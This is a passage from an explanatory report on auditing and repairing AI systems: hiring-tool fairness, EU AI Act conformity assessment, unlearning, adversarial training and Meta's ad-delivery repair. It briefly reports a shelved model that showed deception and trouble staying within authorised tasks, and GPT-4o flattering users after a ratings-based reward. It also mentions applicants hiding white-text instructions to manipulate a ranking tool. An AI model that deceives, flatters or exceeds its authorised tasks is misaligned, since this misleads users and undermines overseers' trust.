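| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | No data | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | No data | 22.5% | 6.6% |

The products of all three companies in the first audit improved, and all outperformed those of the two companies it had not covered. IBM's improved least and still misclassified one in six darker-skinned women.

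The comparison would be stronger with 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos. Without them, we can't tell whether those two had stayed the same or had improved from even worse results. Face analysis was getting better everywhere at the time, so the audit can't account for the whole drop. The companies also knew which kind of photograph had brought them bad publicity, and a new set of photographs might have shown smaller gains. Still, the audit probably caused a good part of the improvement, because it would be a strange coincidence if all three companies that received bad publicity had, for unrelated reasons, overtaken the two that didn't.

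It differed from a New York bias audit in several ways that seem to matter. The researchers chose the products themselves and didn't need the companies' permission. They tested every product on the same photographs, so customers could compare them. They also published the companies' names and later checked the products again. New York's audits use data from each employer's applicants or from applicants pooled across several employers, so comparing two published ratios is little help in judging which vendor has the better tool.

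The face-analysis method is hard to apply to hiring. Anyone could pay to send photographs to the face-analysis products over the internet, but the ranking tool runs inside the supermarket's hiring system. A researcher could send in invented applications but would see only who got an interview, which also depends on the recruiters' decisions. Outsiders would need a legal right of access or a court's backing, as in the court-supervised repair of Meta's advertising system. Even an accurate product can be a bad idea, and cutting the error rate to 1.5% doesn't settle whether a shop should guess its customers' sex.

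### Conformity assessment in the EU

The EU AI Act takes almost the opposite approach to New York's. It sets many requirements for hiring tools but doesn't require an outsider to check that the tools meet them.

Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. In the text of the Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with this year's changes marked, most of the listed high-risk uses follow a procedure called internal control. For the ranking tool, it goes like this:

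1. The supplier verifies that its quality management system, the set of procedures by which it develops and monitors its products, meets Article 17 of the Act.
2. It examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy.
3. It checks that the way it designed the tool, and the way it plans to monitor it after sale, match the documentation.
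4. It signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, the same two letters that appear on toys and kettles.

This is more serious than filling in ALTAI, because the declaration has legal force and a national authority can ask to see the file later. But the CE mark on a hiring tool does not mean that an independent laboratory has tested it.

Outside bodies assess some systems. For AI in products such as medical devices, the provider follows the existing procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body. This is an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, can also need a notified body. Their provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or, where they exist, the Commission's common specifications. The notified body examines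 the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and can run its own tests if the provider's are not good enough. Its certificate for a biometric system lasts at most four years.

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard whose reference the European Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. Companies don't have to follow it, but a provider that does gets a presumption of conformity. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission says such manufacturers are "automatically deemed compliant" with the corresponding law. In practice, the provider doesn't have to argue from scratch that its method is good enough, and a regulator that disagrees has to explain why following the standard wasn't sufficient.

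The presumption only extends to the requirements that the standard covers. A standard on record-keeping can't create a presumption that a system is accurate.

### Late standards and new dates

In 2023, before legislators had finished the AI Act, the European Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for it. The Commission replaced this request with an amended version in 2025. The organisations' joint committee, JTC 21, took on the work and missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, so providers faced having to meet requirements such as "an appropriate level" of accuracy with no official account of how to show that they had.

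Legislators instead postponed the duties through an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Accounts differ on when it was adopted because it passed through several stages. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the regulation was signed on 8 July, the date in its title (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

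The duties now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned, for the stand-alone uses that the Act lists, including hiring. For AI in regulated products such as machinery, they start on 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months. Both dates are fixed, even if the standards are not ready by then.

EN 18286:2026 sets out the quality management system that a provider needs, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard in support of the Act. The Commission then cited it in the Official Journal through an implementing decision, and it has applied since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The supplier of the ranking tool can therefore use a harmonised standard for step 1 of its conformity assessment, but not yet for step 2, which covers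 whether the tool itself is good enough.

JTC 21's other main projects for high-risk systems are still in preparation.

| Subject of the draft | What it could give the ranking tool's supplier | Would it supply tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A procedure for finding and judging possible harms | No |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Rules on what to record and what to tell the supermarket | Partly, since a tester can check a log |
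| Accuracy and robustness | Measures, and methods for testing against them | Yes |
| Bias | Ways to measure gaps between groups and reduce them | Yes |
| Quality and governance of datasets | Checks on the 40,000 old applications | Partly |
| Cybersecurity | Protection against attacks such as hidden instructions | Partly |
| Evaluation of language-processing and image-recognition systems | Detailed test methods for particular kinds of model | Yes |

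The supplier most needs the drafts that would contain real tests, but those drafts may well leave the provider to set the thresholds, as the draft on risk management does.

### Who writes the standards

If following a standard creates a presumption of compliance with the law, the people who draft it have some of the power of legislators. In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group said a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the standards committee's minutes and working documents. It relied on rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, which held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

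The group had earlier asked for the experts' affiliations, and the Commission replied that it held no documents showing them. In its answer to the Ombudsman, the Commission described standard-setting as "private, independently operating", market-driven and based on consensus. Seven of its officials had registered as observers on JTC 21, where they attend meetings and explain the law but do not draft the standards. The Commission reviews each finished standard before citing it and can withdraw the reference if Parliament or a member state later objects.

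The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November 2026, found no maladministration. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards and is working to involve civil society more. She stressed that procedures for writing such influential rules should be transparent, but only suggested ways for the Commission to encourage the standards organisations to be more open.

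Secrecy is a practical problem as well as a democratic one. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers who want details to their national standards body. A supplier with an employee on the committee can start preparing for the bias standard now. A small competitor or a group representing jobseekers may have to wait for a formal consultation, by which time the main choices are harder to change.

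### What a management certificate covers

EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 are both standards for an organisation's procedures. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI and has been available since December 2023. A company can pay a certification body to check whether it follows ISO/IEC 42001 and can show the certificate to customers. The AI Act's procedure for hiring tools doesn't require a certificate under either standard, but a buyer who can't test a tool may find one reassuring.

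A certified supplier could still sell an unfair tool. Suppose its procedures require staff to calculate and record impact ratios every quarter, and to alert a manager if any ratio falls below 0.45, a threshold the company set itself. The ranking tool's ratio for minority women is 0.49, so nobody alerts the manager. A certifier who looks at the records will find that staff did the calculation on time, used the right formula and filed the result. A good certifier would question the threshold, but the certificate is for having and following a procedure.

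The same can happen with robustness if the supplier follows a procedure that never tests scanned applications. A certificate may also cover only one office or product line, and buyers don't always read its scope.

ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 are not interchangeable. BSI (2026), a certification company, compared the duties in Article 17 of the AI Act with existing standards. ISO/IEC 42001 has controls for managing data, but a company can select which controls to apply, and BSI found nothing in it on reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities. The older ISO 9001, for quality management in general, covers even less of the article. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office signalled in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 matched the Act's requirements only in part. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard, so a supplier certified to it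 gets no presumption of conformity. A supplier that follows EN 18286 gets that presumption for the quality management duties in Article 17, but not for the accuracy or robustness of its tool.

BSI has an obvious interest in companies needing another standard, but its comparison is easy to check against the Act.

There is still a good case for process standards. Test results go out of date when the supplier retrains the ranking tool or the chain opens shops in a new region. A procedure that requires somebody to repeat the test after each change helps protect applicants from problems the change may have introduced. Some duties also exist only as procedures, such as telling customers about a serious fault. Testing the model can't show whether the supplier will do this, but an assessor can check who is responsible for it and what happened last time.

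A single process standard can also cover both hiring tools and X-ray readers, which makes it quicker to write than a separate test for each. This is probably part of why EN 18286 came first. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, contributed to the standard and supports it. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) presents ANEC's argument that the standard turns legal requirements into practical processes that others can verify, and so strengthens safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI.

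That case is convincing if someone verifies the processes and looks at what they produced. The supermarket has more leverage than an applicant or an overstretched city department because it can refuse to buy. It can ask a certified supplier for the latest impact ratios and miss rates, the thresholds and when the supplier set them, and an example of a release the supplier delayed because of a bad result. A supplier that has followed its own procedures will have the numbers on file.

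## Repairing a system that fails

The supplier of the ranking tool now knows that a recruiter is half as likely to open an application from a minority woman as one from a majority man. Engineers who get a result like this tend to start changing the model, because that is the part they know how to change. But the cause may be somewhere else, and then a better model won't help the applicants much. A more careful repair has five steps:

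1. Reproduce the failure on saved applications with the same version of the tool, and write down the threshold that the repair has to reach.
2. Find out whether the failure comes from the data, the label, the model, the threshold or the use.
3. Choose where to intervene. This is usually at the source, but a supplier that can't get better data may have to change how recruiters use the scores.
4. Re-test every requirement on new applications, including the requirements that the tool passed before.
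5. Watch the repaired tool in use, and keep the old version in case the repair makes things worse.

The label is the outcome a model learns to predict, which for the ranking tool is an invitation to interview. The second step is to find the cause of the failure, and a few simple comparisons can narrow the search.

| Possible source | A clue in the ranking tool | A repair that would fit |
|---|---|---|
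| Data | Scores are least accurate for minority women, who sent few of the 40,000 old applications | Collect more of their applications |
| Label | The trial panel finds many women suitable whom the old recruiters never invited | Train on work-trial results instead |
| Model | The gap shrinks when a tester hides career breaks from the model | Remove that input or limit its effect |
| Threshold | The gap is much smaller among the top 3,000 than the top 2,000 | Pay recruiters to read 3,000 |
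| Use | On busy days, recruiters stop after the first 1,400 | Change their workload or instructions |

The American model that selected patients for extra care had a bad label, because it predicted their costs instead of their needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports work with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. The paper measured bias as the number of extra chronic conditions Black patients had compared with white patients with the same score, and the new label cut that number by 84%.

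### Withdrawing a system or not releasing it

Some systems are not worth repairing. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Reuters, 2018) described a tool much like the supplier's. Amazon had trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and it marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Engineers made it ignore that word and others, but they couldn't be sure it wouldn't discriminate against women in some other way. Amazon eventually disbanded the team.

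OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026 (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. An internal threshold can therefore stop the launch of an expensive product. But OpenAI set the threshold and ran the tests itself, and outsiders can't tell how close the model came to passing.

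Before starting a repair, the supplier should decide how much time and money to spend and what result would make it give up, because after six months of work almost any improvement looks like enough.

### Repairing unfairness

Researchers sort repairs for unfairness by when they happen: before, during or after training.

The simplest repair before training is reweighting, which Kamiran and Calders (2012) describe in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. It makes some old cases count for more than others, so that the label is no longer associated with the group. Write *P(g)* for the share of cases from group *g*, *P(y)* for the share with label *y*, and *P(g, y)* for the share with both. If group and label had nothing to do with each other, *P(g, y)* would equal *P(g) × P(y)*. The weight *w* has to turn the actual share into that one:

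*w × P(g, y) = P(g) × P(y), so w = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)*

Suppose a small employer has 1,000 past applications. Men sent 40% of them, recruiters invited 50% of the applicants, and 26% of the applicants were invited men. The weight for an invited man is 0.40 × 0.50 / 0.26, or 0.77.

| | Applications | Expected if unrelated | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, invited | 260 | 200 | 0.77 | 200 |
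| Men, not invited | 140 | 200 | 1.43 | 200 |
| Women, invited | 240 | 300 | 1.25 | 300 |
| Women, not invited | 360 | 300 | 0.83 | 300 |

Recruiters invited 65% of the men and 40% of the women. In the weighted data, both figures are 50%, and the supplier hasn't had to change or delete any records. Amsterdam used this method on its welfare model.

Reweighting changes only what the model learns from. The trained model may still select men and women at different rates, because it may score applicants higher for something that men more often have, such as an unbroken work history. The method also assumes that the gap in the labels is an error. If men really had been better suited to these jobs, the weights would teach the model something false. When a group is very small, a handful of old cases can get huge weights and dominate the training.

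Repairs during training change the goal. A model normally learns by reducing its error, and engineers can add a penalty for the gap between groups:

*minimise error + λ × gap*

When λ (lambda) is zero, fairness plays no role in training. As engineers raise λ, the gap narrows but the model becomes less accurate. They need to know each applicant's group to train the model, but not to use it.

Repairs made after training change the cut-offs but not the model. Suppose the supermarket chain wants recruiters to read applications from equal numbers of women and men, so it takes the top 1,000 of each instead of the top 2,000 overall. That adds 200 women and drops 200 men. Say 100 of those women and 120 of those men are suitable.

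| | Women before | Men before | Women after | Men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 16% | 24% | 20% | 20% |
| Miss rate | 40% | 40% | 30% | 48% |
| False discovery rate | 25% | 25% | 30% | 22% |

The selection rates are now equal, but the tool misses nearly half of the suitable men. It met the miss-rate requirement before the repair but may now fail it, which is why the fourth step covers every requirement.

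Separate cut-offs may also be illegal. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-off scores for employment-related tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A supplier with American customers may therefore have to use a repair that works less well.

### Which fairness repair works best

In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 17 repair methods on eight decision tasks, using four measures of fairness and 11 of performance, such as accuracy. The methods significantly improved fairness in 46% of the combinations studied and significantly reduced performance in 53%. In 25%, both fairness and performance got worse. No method was best in every case, and the most successful one beat the others in only 30% of cases.

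Cruz and Hardt (2024) argued in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that many earlier comparisons had been unfair to the oldest and simplest method, adjusting the cut-offs after training. Suppose one repaired model is 80% accurate with a gap of five points between groups, and another is 78% accurate with a gap of two. These figures aren't enough to tell which repair is better, because the models may have started from different accuracies and they ended with different gaps.

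They solved this by undoing each repair. For every model, they chose the cut-offs that gave the highest accuracy, regardless of fairness, which showed how good its underlying scores were. They then took the model with the best scores and adjusted its cut-offs to reach each possible gap in error rates. They evaluated thousands of models on several datasets, most of them from US census surveys. At every size of gap, the adjusted model was about as accurate as, or more accurate than, any model repaired by another method.

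The two studies are more compatible than they seem. Chen and colleagues show that a method picked off the shelf often fails. Cruz and Hardt show that a team with a good model and the freedom to set cut-offs by group probably doesn't need a more sophisticated method. They studied tables of data with group membership recorded, so their result may not apply to images or text. It is also of little use to an employer that can't legally set cut-offs by group. I expect the supplier would do best to train the most accurate model it can, try group cut-offs to see what is achievable, and then look for a lawful repair that comes close to that result.

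### Making a model more robust

The standard repair for a model that small edits can fool is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the model while it learns. For each training example they search for the small change that hurts the model most, and then train it on the changed example with the right answer attached:

*minimise over the model's weights: the average of [ the largest error on any x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε ]*

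Searching for attacks makes training require much more computation. If each attack takes seven steps, every round of training needs about eight passes through the model instead of one. This kind of training also usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2018) tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The attacker could change the brightness of each pixel by about 3%. Ordinary training gave 95% accuracy on clean photographs and almost none under attack. Adversarial training gave 87% on clean photographs and 46% under a strong attack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports 94% on clean photographs and 74% under attack, achieved with far more computing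 power and artificial training images. The researchers predict that with further scaling, accuracy under attack would level off at around 90%. People would probably do no better, because some attacks alter a photograph so much that its original label no longer fits.

The supplier could train the ranking tool on copies of old applications altered with typos, synonyms and new layouts. This takes little compute for a small model. It protects only against the kinds of change the supplier thought of, so an applicant who hides instructions in white text may still manipulate the ranking.

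Provable repair offers a guarantee instead. Suppose the tool scores 500 scanned applications below 50 when each should get at least 50. Engineers pick one layer of the neural network and look for a change Δ to its weights. If the score responds to Δ in a straight line, each application gives one simple condition:

*old score + (sensitivity × Δ) ≥ 50*

A standard solver can find the smallest Δ that satisfies all 500 conditions, or prove that no change to that layer will. In an ordinary network, the score is not linear in the weights, because changing the weights also changes which neurons switch on. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) avoids this problem by using two copies of the network. One determines which neurons are on and stays fixed, while the other calculates the values and receives the edits.

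Tao and Thakur (2024) extended the idea to whole ranges of inputs in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*. Their method repaired networks from a verification competition within 45 seconds each, and they also used it on image classifiers and a language model that sorts sentences by sentiment. These networks are far smaller than those behind current chatbots.

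The guarantee covers exactly what the engineers wrote down. The 500 scans will get the specified scores, but other scans may still get wrong ones. The edit can also cause errors on typed applications that the system used to score correctly, so a provable repair needs re-testing as much as any other.

### Removing data and knowledge

An applicant may ask the supplier to delete her application after a model has been trained on it. Deleting the database record is easy, but removing the application's effect on the model is hard. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data.

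Exact unlearning retrains the model without the deleted data. To make this faster, *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) proposed dividing the training data into separate parts, training a small model on each and combining their predictions by vote. If the supplier divides its 40,000 applications into 20 parts, deleting one application requires retraining only one of the 20 small models. In the paper's tests, this method was 4.6 times as fast as full retraining on a dataset of purchases and 2.5 times as fast on photographs of house numbers.

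The saving shrinks quickly as requests arrive. If 40 random applicants ask for deletion at once, their applications will fall in about 17 of the 20 parts, so the supplier might as well retrain everything. Models trained on small parts can also be less accurate.

Developers don't want to retrain a large language model for each deletion request, so they mostly use approximate unlearning. They train the finished model a little further to raise its error on the material it should forget while keeping its error low on everything else. They can also use this method to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more harmful. The model then stops answering questions about such topics, but the knowledge may still be in its weights.

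The evidence suggests that it often is. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the facts they had supposedly forgotten, then tested them on other forgotten facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, recovered forgotten material without retraining. They stored the weights less precisely, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run. With unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general usefulness, models retained an average of 21% of the forgotten material before this compression and 83% after it.

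Two other results from 2025 are more encouraging. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues trained a partly scrambled copy of an unlearned model to imitate the original. The copy learned the original's behaviour without all of its hidden knowledge. On their test tasks, it resisted relearning about as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the computation. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the data before training. Their models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, far more than models repaired afterwards, but could still use dangerous information in the prompt.

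A developer that releases a model's weights shouldn't count on approximate unlearning, since anyone can retrain or compress the model. Approximate unlearning is more useful when the developer keeps the weights and users can only send prompts, but the developer should still test the exact compressed version it runs.

American regulators have sometimes avoided the technical problem by ordering companies to delete the whole model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that it accused of misleading users about face recognition and keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos and the models it had developed with them. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete models built on data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without proper parental consent.

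Such an order removes the benefit of breaking the law, which a fine may not do. But it's blunt, because it would require deleting even a model trained on millions of lawful records and only a few unlawful ones. It also can't recall copies of the model or products that other companies have already built with it.

### Changing how a language model behaves

When a chatbot behaves badly, its developer has roughly three options. The developer can retrain the model, which may fix the cause but takes time and can disturb other behaviour. It can change the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation), which takes minutes and is easy to reverse but may only partly work. Or it can roll back to the previous version, if that version is still available and behaved better.

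OpenAI used all three in the spring of 2025. On 25 April it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that the chatbot had become excessively flattering. It praised bad ideas and encouraged people's anger and doubts. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage. The next day it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

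OpenAI (2025) explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. It had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People tend to like agreement, and OpenAI believed the new reward had weakened the main one, which had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked helpful on its own.

The update had scored well on standard evaluations, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery in its release process and went ahead. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when test results are good.

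The rollback worked quickly because OpenAI had kept the old model and controlled every copy in use. A company that had released the weights for download could not have replaced the copies people already had. But a rollback brings back the old version's faults, and the developer still has the harder job of making the next update without the flattery, which requires the test for flattery it lacked the first time.

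### Meta's repair of its housing advertisements

To settle a lawsuit, Meta changed how Facebook and Instagram deliver housing advertisements. Because of the settlement, this repair has agreed measures, deadlines and public results, which few repairs have.

Advertisers choose who may see an ad, and Meta's software then shows it mostly to the people it predicts are likely to respond. In June 2022, the US government filed a complaint alleging that these predictions relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex, so that some groups saw fewer housing ads than they should have. Meta denied wrongdoing. Under the US Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta paid a penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System. The agreement would last four years if the two sides could agree on targets for the system.

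The system compares two audiences. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's choices and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days, and people who see more ads count for more. The actual audience is those who were shown this ad. Variance here is not the usual statistical term. In Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and its later reports, the consulting firm that reviews the system calculates it like this:

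*variance = ½ × the sum over groups of | share of eligible impressions − share of actual impressions |*

An impression is one display of an ad. Suppose the eligible shares are 60% white, 15% Hispanic, 15% African American and 10% other, and the actual shares are 70%, 12%, 8% and 10%. The differences add up to 20 points, and the variance is half of that, or 10%. Meta would have to move 10% of impressions between groups to make the two audiences match.

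Coverage is the percentage of housing ads whose variance is at or below a threshold, either 10% or 5%. Both sides accepted that some ads would exceed the threshold.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how the system reduces variance. Each time a user could see an ad, Meta holds an automatic auction, in which an ad's value is

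*bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score*

The repair applies a multiplier to an ad's bid. Suppose an ad has a bid of 10, a response rate of 0.05 and a quality score of 0.2. Its value is 10 × 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.7, so it loses to a rival ad worth 0.8. With a multiplier of 1.4, its value becomes 14 × 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.9 and it wins. The system measures the variance regularly as the ad runs, and a model's output determines whether the bid is raised or lowered. The model doesn't receive any individual user's race or sex.

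The targets rose in three stages during 2023 and then stayed the same. These figures are for ads with at least 300 impressions and come from Guidehouse's first, third and fourth reports and its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (October 2024).

| Coverage | Target, April 2023 | Result, Jan–Apr 2023 | Target from Dec 2023 | Result, Sept–Dec 2023 | Result, Jan–Apr 2024 | Result, May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
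| Sex, variance up to 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, up to 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 84.2% | 86.3% |
| Race, up to 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
| Race, up to 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 59.5% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target, sometimes narrowly. The figures improved over time, but they don't show how much the repair contributed to them, because the table has no results for the same ads without the repair.

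Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse's coverage figures matched Meta's exactly, as expected, because Guidehouse applied the same formula to totals Meta supplied. It had no data on individual users, so it tested other parts of the process on 10,000 invented ads.

Even this limited review found faults. Questions about the invented data led Meta to discover that it was sometimes sampling too few eligible users, and it replaced the faulty software in January 2024. Guidehouse also reported that Meta had left some housing ads out of the calculation because advertisers had also listed them under a second category, such as credit. Neither fault was large enough to turn a pass into a fail.

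Race is the weakest measurement. Meta estimates it from surname and ZIP code, then adds random noise to protect privacy. In Guidehouse's first test on invented ads, the noise cut coverage at the 5% threshold from 54.2% to 32.9%, so on average it made Meta's results look worse. Results for a single ad could vary widely, and one ad's variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% over 30 runs on the same impressions.

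The larger problem is what the measures leave out. They count impressions, not people, so in an example from Imana and colleagues, an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. Coverage also treats an ad with a thousand impressions and one with a million as equal. The race target allows Meta to exempt 19% of ads. Using about 33,000 political ads as a stand-in, Imana and colleagues calculated that exempting the largest 19% would leave out 79% of all impressions, though they don't show that Meta did this. The complaint also covered religion, disability and family status, which the system doesn't measure.

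To see what the repair changed, Imana and colleagues bought 36 pairs of identical ads at $20 each and labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the system on. The ads were really for things like golf, hair products and universities, because running an undeclared housing ad would break Meta's rules. For race, the variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it. For sex, it was already below 5% without the system in 15 of the 18 pairs.

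This is good evidence that the repair does what the settlement requires. However, outsiders can't see the eligible shares, so the researchers estimated them from the average of the repaired ads, which may make those ads look closer to the target than they are.

With the system on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12% more. In four of six tests with the hair product ad, both of the groups compared saw less of it, so the gap had narrowed partly because the better-served group lost out. The settlement doesn't prohibit narrowing the gap this way. Splitting the budget equally between groups and running a separate campaign for each reached more people in every group for the same money, so the loss seems avoidable.

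Meta extended the system to US job and credit ads in October 2023, according to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* by its civil rights chief, Austin (2023). No court had set targets for those ads. When Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad under the housing label, 43 to 44% of its impressions went to Black users. Under the job and credit labels, the figure was 55 to 60%, close to the 60 to 65% without repair. This was only one ad, repeated on three audiences, but the results suggest that the system made a larger correction where someone was checking.

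The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's public page on the case lists five reports by the reviewer, the last covering the summer of 2024. The page was last updated in January 2025 and doesn't show whether the agreement expired on schedule, ended early or continued in some form. Meta's duties under the agreement last only for its term, so if it has expired, nothing in it would stop Meta from weakening the system or switching it off.

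## Designing for compliance from the start

Some repairs are hard only because of decisions the supplier made years earlier. The supplier can't reconstruct last year's rejections if the tool never stored the scores, and it can't easily remove one applicant's influence from a model trained on all 40,000 applications at once. It could have avoided both problems by planning for the requirements from the start.

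### Ethics by Design

*Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021) offers guidance to researchers who apply for EU funding. The European Commission requested it, but it isn't official EU guidance and applicants don't have to follow it. It starts from six principles that closely resemble the expert group's seven, derives requirements from them, and turns those requirements into 63 tasks across six phases of development.

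| Phase | Number of tasks | What one task could mean for the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | 2 | Ask jobseekers as well as recruiters what could go wrong |
| Requirements | 5 | Reject a type of model that nobody could explain to an applicant |
| High-level design | 21 | Plan a record of every score that a person can review |
| Data collection | 6 | Assume the 40,000 old applications are biased until tests show otherwise |
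| Detailed design and development | 21 | Change only the sex on an application and compare the scores |
| Testing | 8 | Check that applicants realise software ranked them |

If a system's aim is incompatible with the principles, the project should stop in the first phase. In the last phase, engineers should treat an ethical failure as seriously as a bug, and shouldn't consider a working system finished until it meets its ethical requirements.

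A single requirement can create work in several phases. To meet the requirement that people know they are dealing with AI, the supplier would add a notice to its specification, design the notice, build it and test whether applicants understand it. A team that remembered the requirement only at the end would probably just test whether the notice appears on the screen.

The designers of this method argue that engineers mostly lack the training to recognise and weigh ethical problems, but are used to working through tasks for things like security and reliability. They reason that giving engineers ethical tasks should therefore achieve more than asking them to philosophise. An ethicist would assess the project early on and handle unusual problems. Some critics find the method cumbersome. The designers reply that half a percent of a project's time could provide weeks of ethical work, but on a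 project of five person-years it would provide only about six working days, which is little time for 63 tasks.

A more serious objection is that the tasks hide choices about values. One task is to make sure that data about people are representative. For the ranking tool, that could mean representative of last year's applicants, the towns where the shops are, or everyone who could do the job. An engineer settles the question by picking a dataset, and the project file then shows a completed task. The designers leave each organisation to decide what a value means for its product, which Mittelstadt considered the hard part.

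I think the tasks work well where the right answer is fairly clear. For example, Dainow and Brey warn that error logs can needlessly expose personal data, which engineers can fix without special training. Tasks containing words like "fair" or "representative" need an extra line in the file recording who decided what the word means in this case, and why.

The AI4People Institute's *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* describes a variant that starts with a preparatory stage, in which senior managers assign responsibilities, and ends with monitoring after launch. Monitoring matters for a tool whose applicants change from year to year.

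### Value sensitive design and IEEE 7000

Value sensitive design starts with the people a technology affects instead of a list of tasks. It combines three kinds of investigation, and a team is supposed to move back and forth between them:

- A conceptual investigation asks who is affected and which values matter to them. For the ranking tool, this might identify people returning to work after caring for a relative.
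- An empirical investigation asks those people about their experiences and priorities. Some may prefer to explain a career break rather than have the software ignore it.
- A technical investigation asks how the design helps or harms those values, such as whether the application form has room for the explanation and whether the model uses it.

Many AI studies refer to value sensitive design but don't consistently carry out all three of its investigations together, according to a literature review by Cociancig and Heuer summarised in CAIS's *Designing Value-Sensitive AI* (2026). If a supplier says it used the method, a buyer should ask whom it interviewed.

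IEEE 7000 is a standard that turns a similar idea into a fixed process. According to *What to Expect From IEEE 7000*, the working group answered more than a thousand comments over three ballots before the standard was approved in June 2021. IEEE (2021) published it that September for organisations of any size. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, describe how to apply it. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the working group, so they are hardly neutral, but they are frank about the costs. The process goes roughly like this:

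1. The team describes the system and where people will use it.
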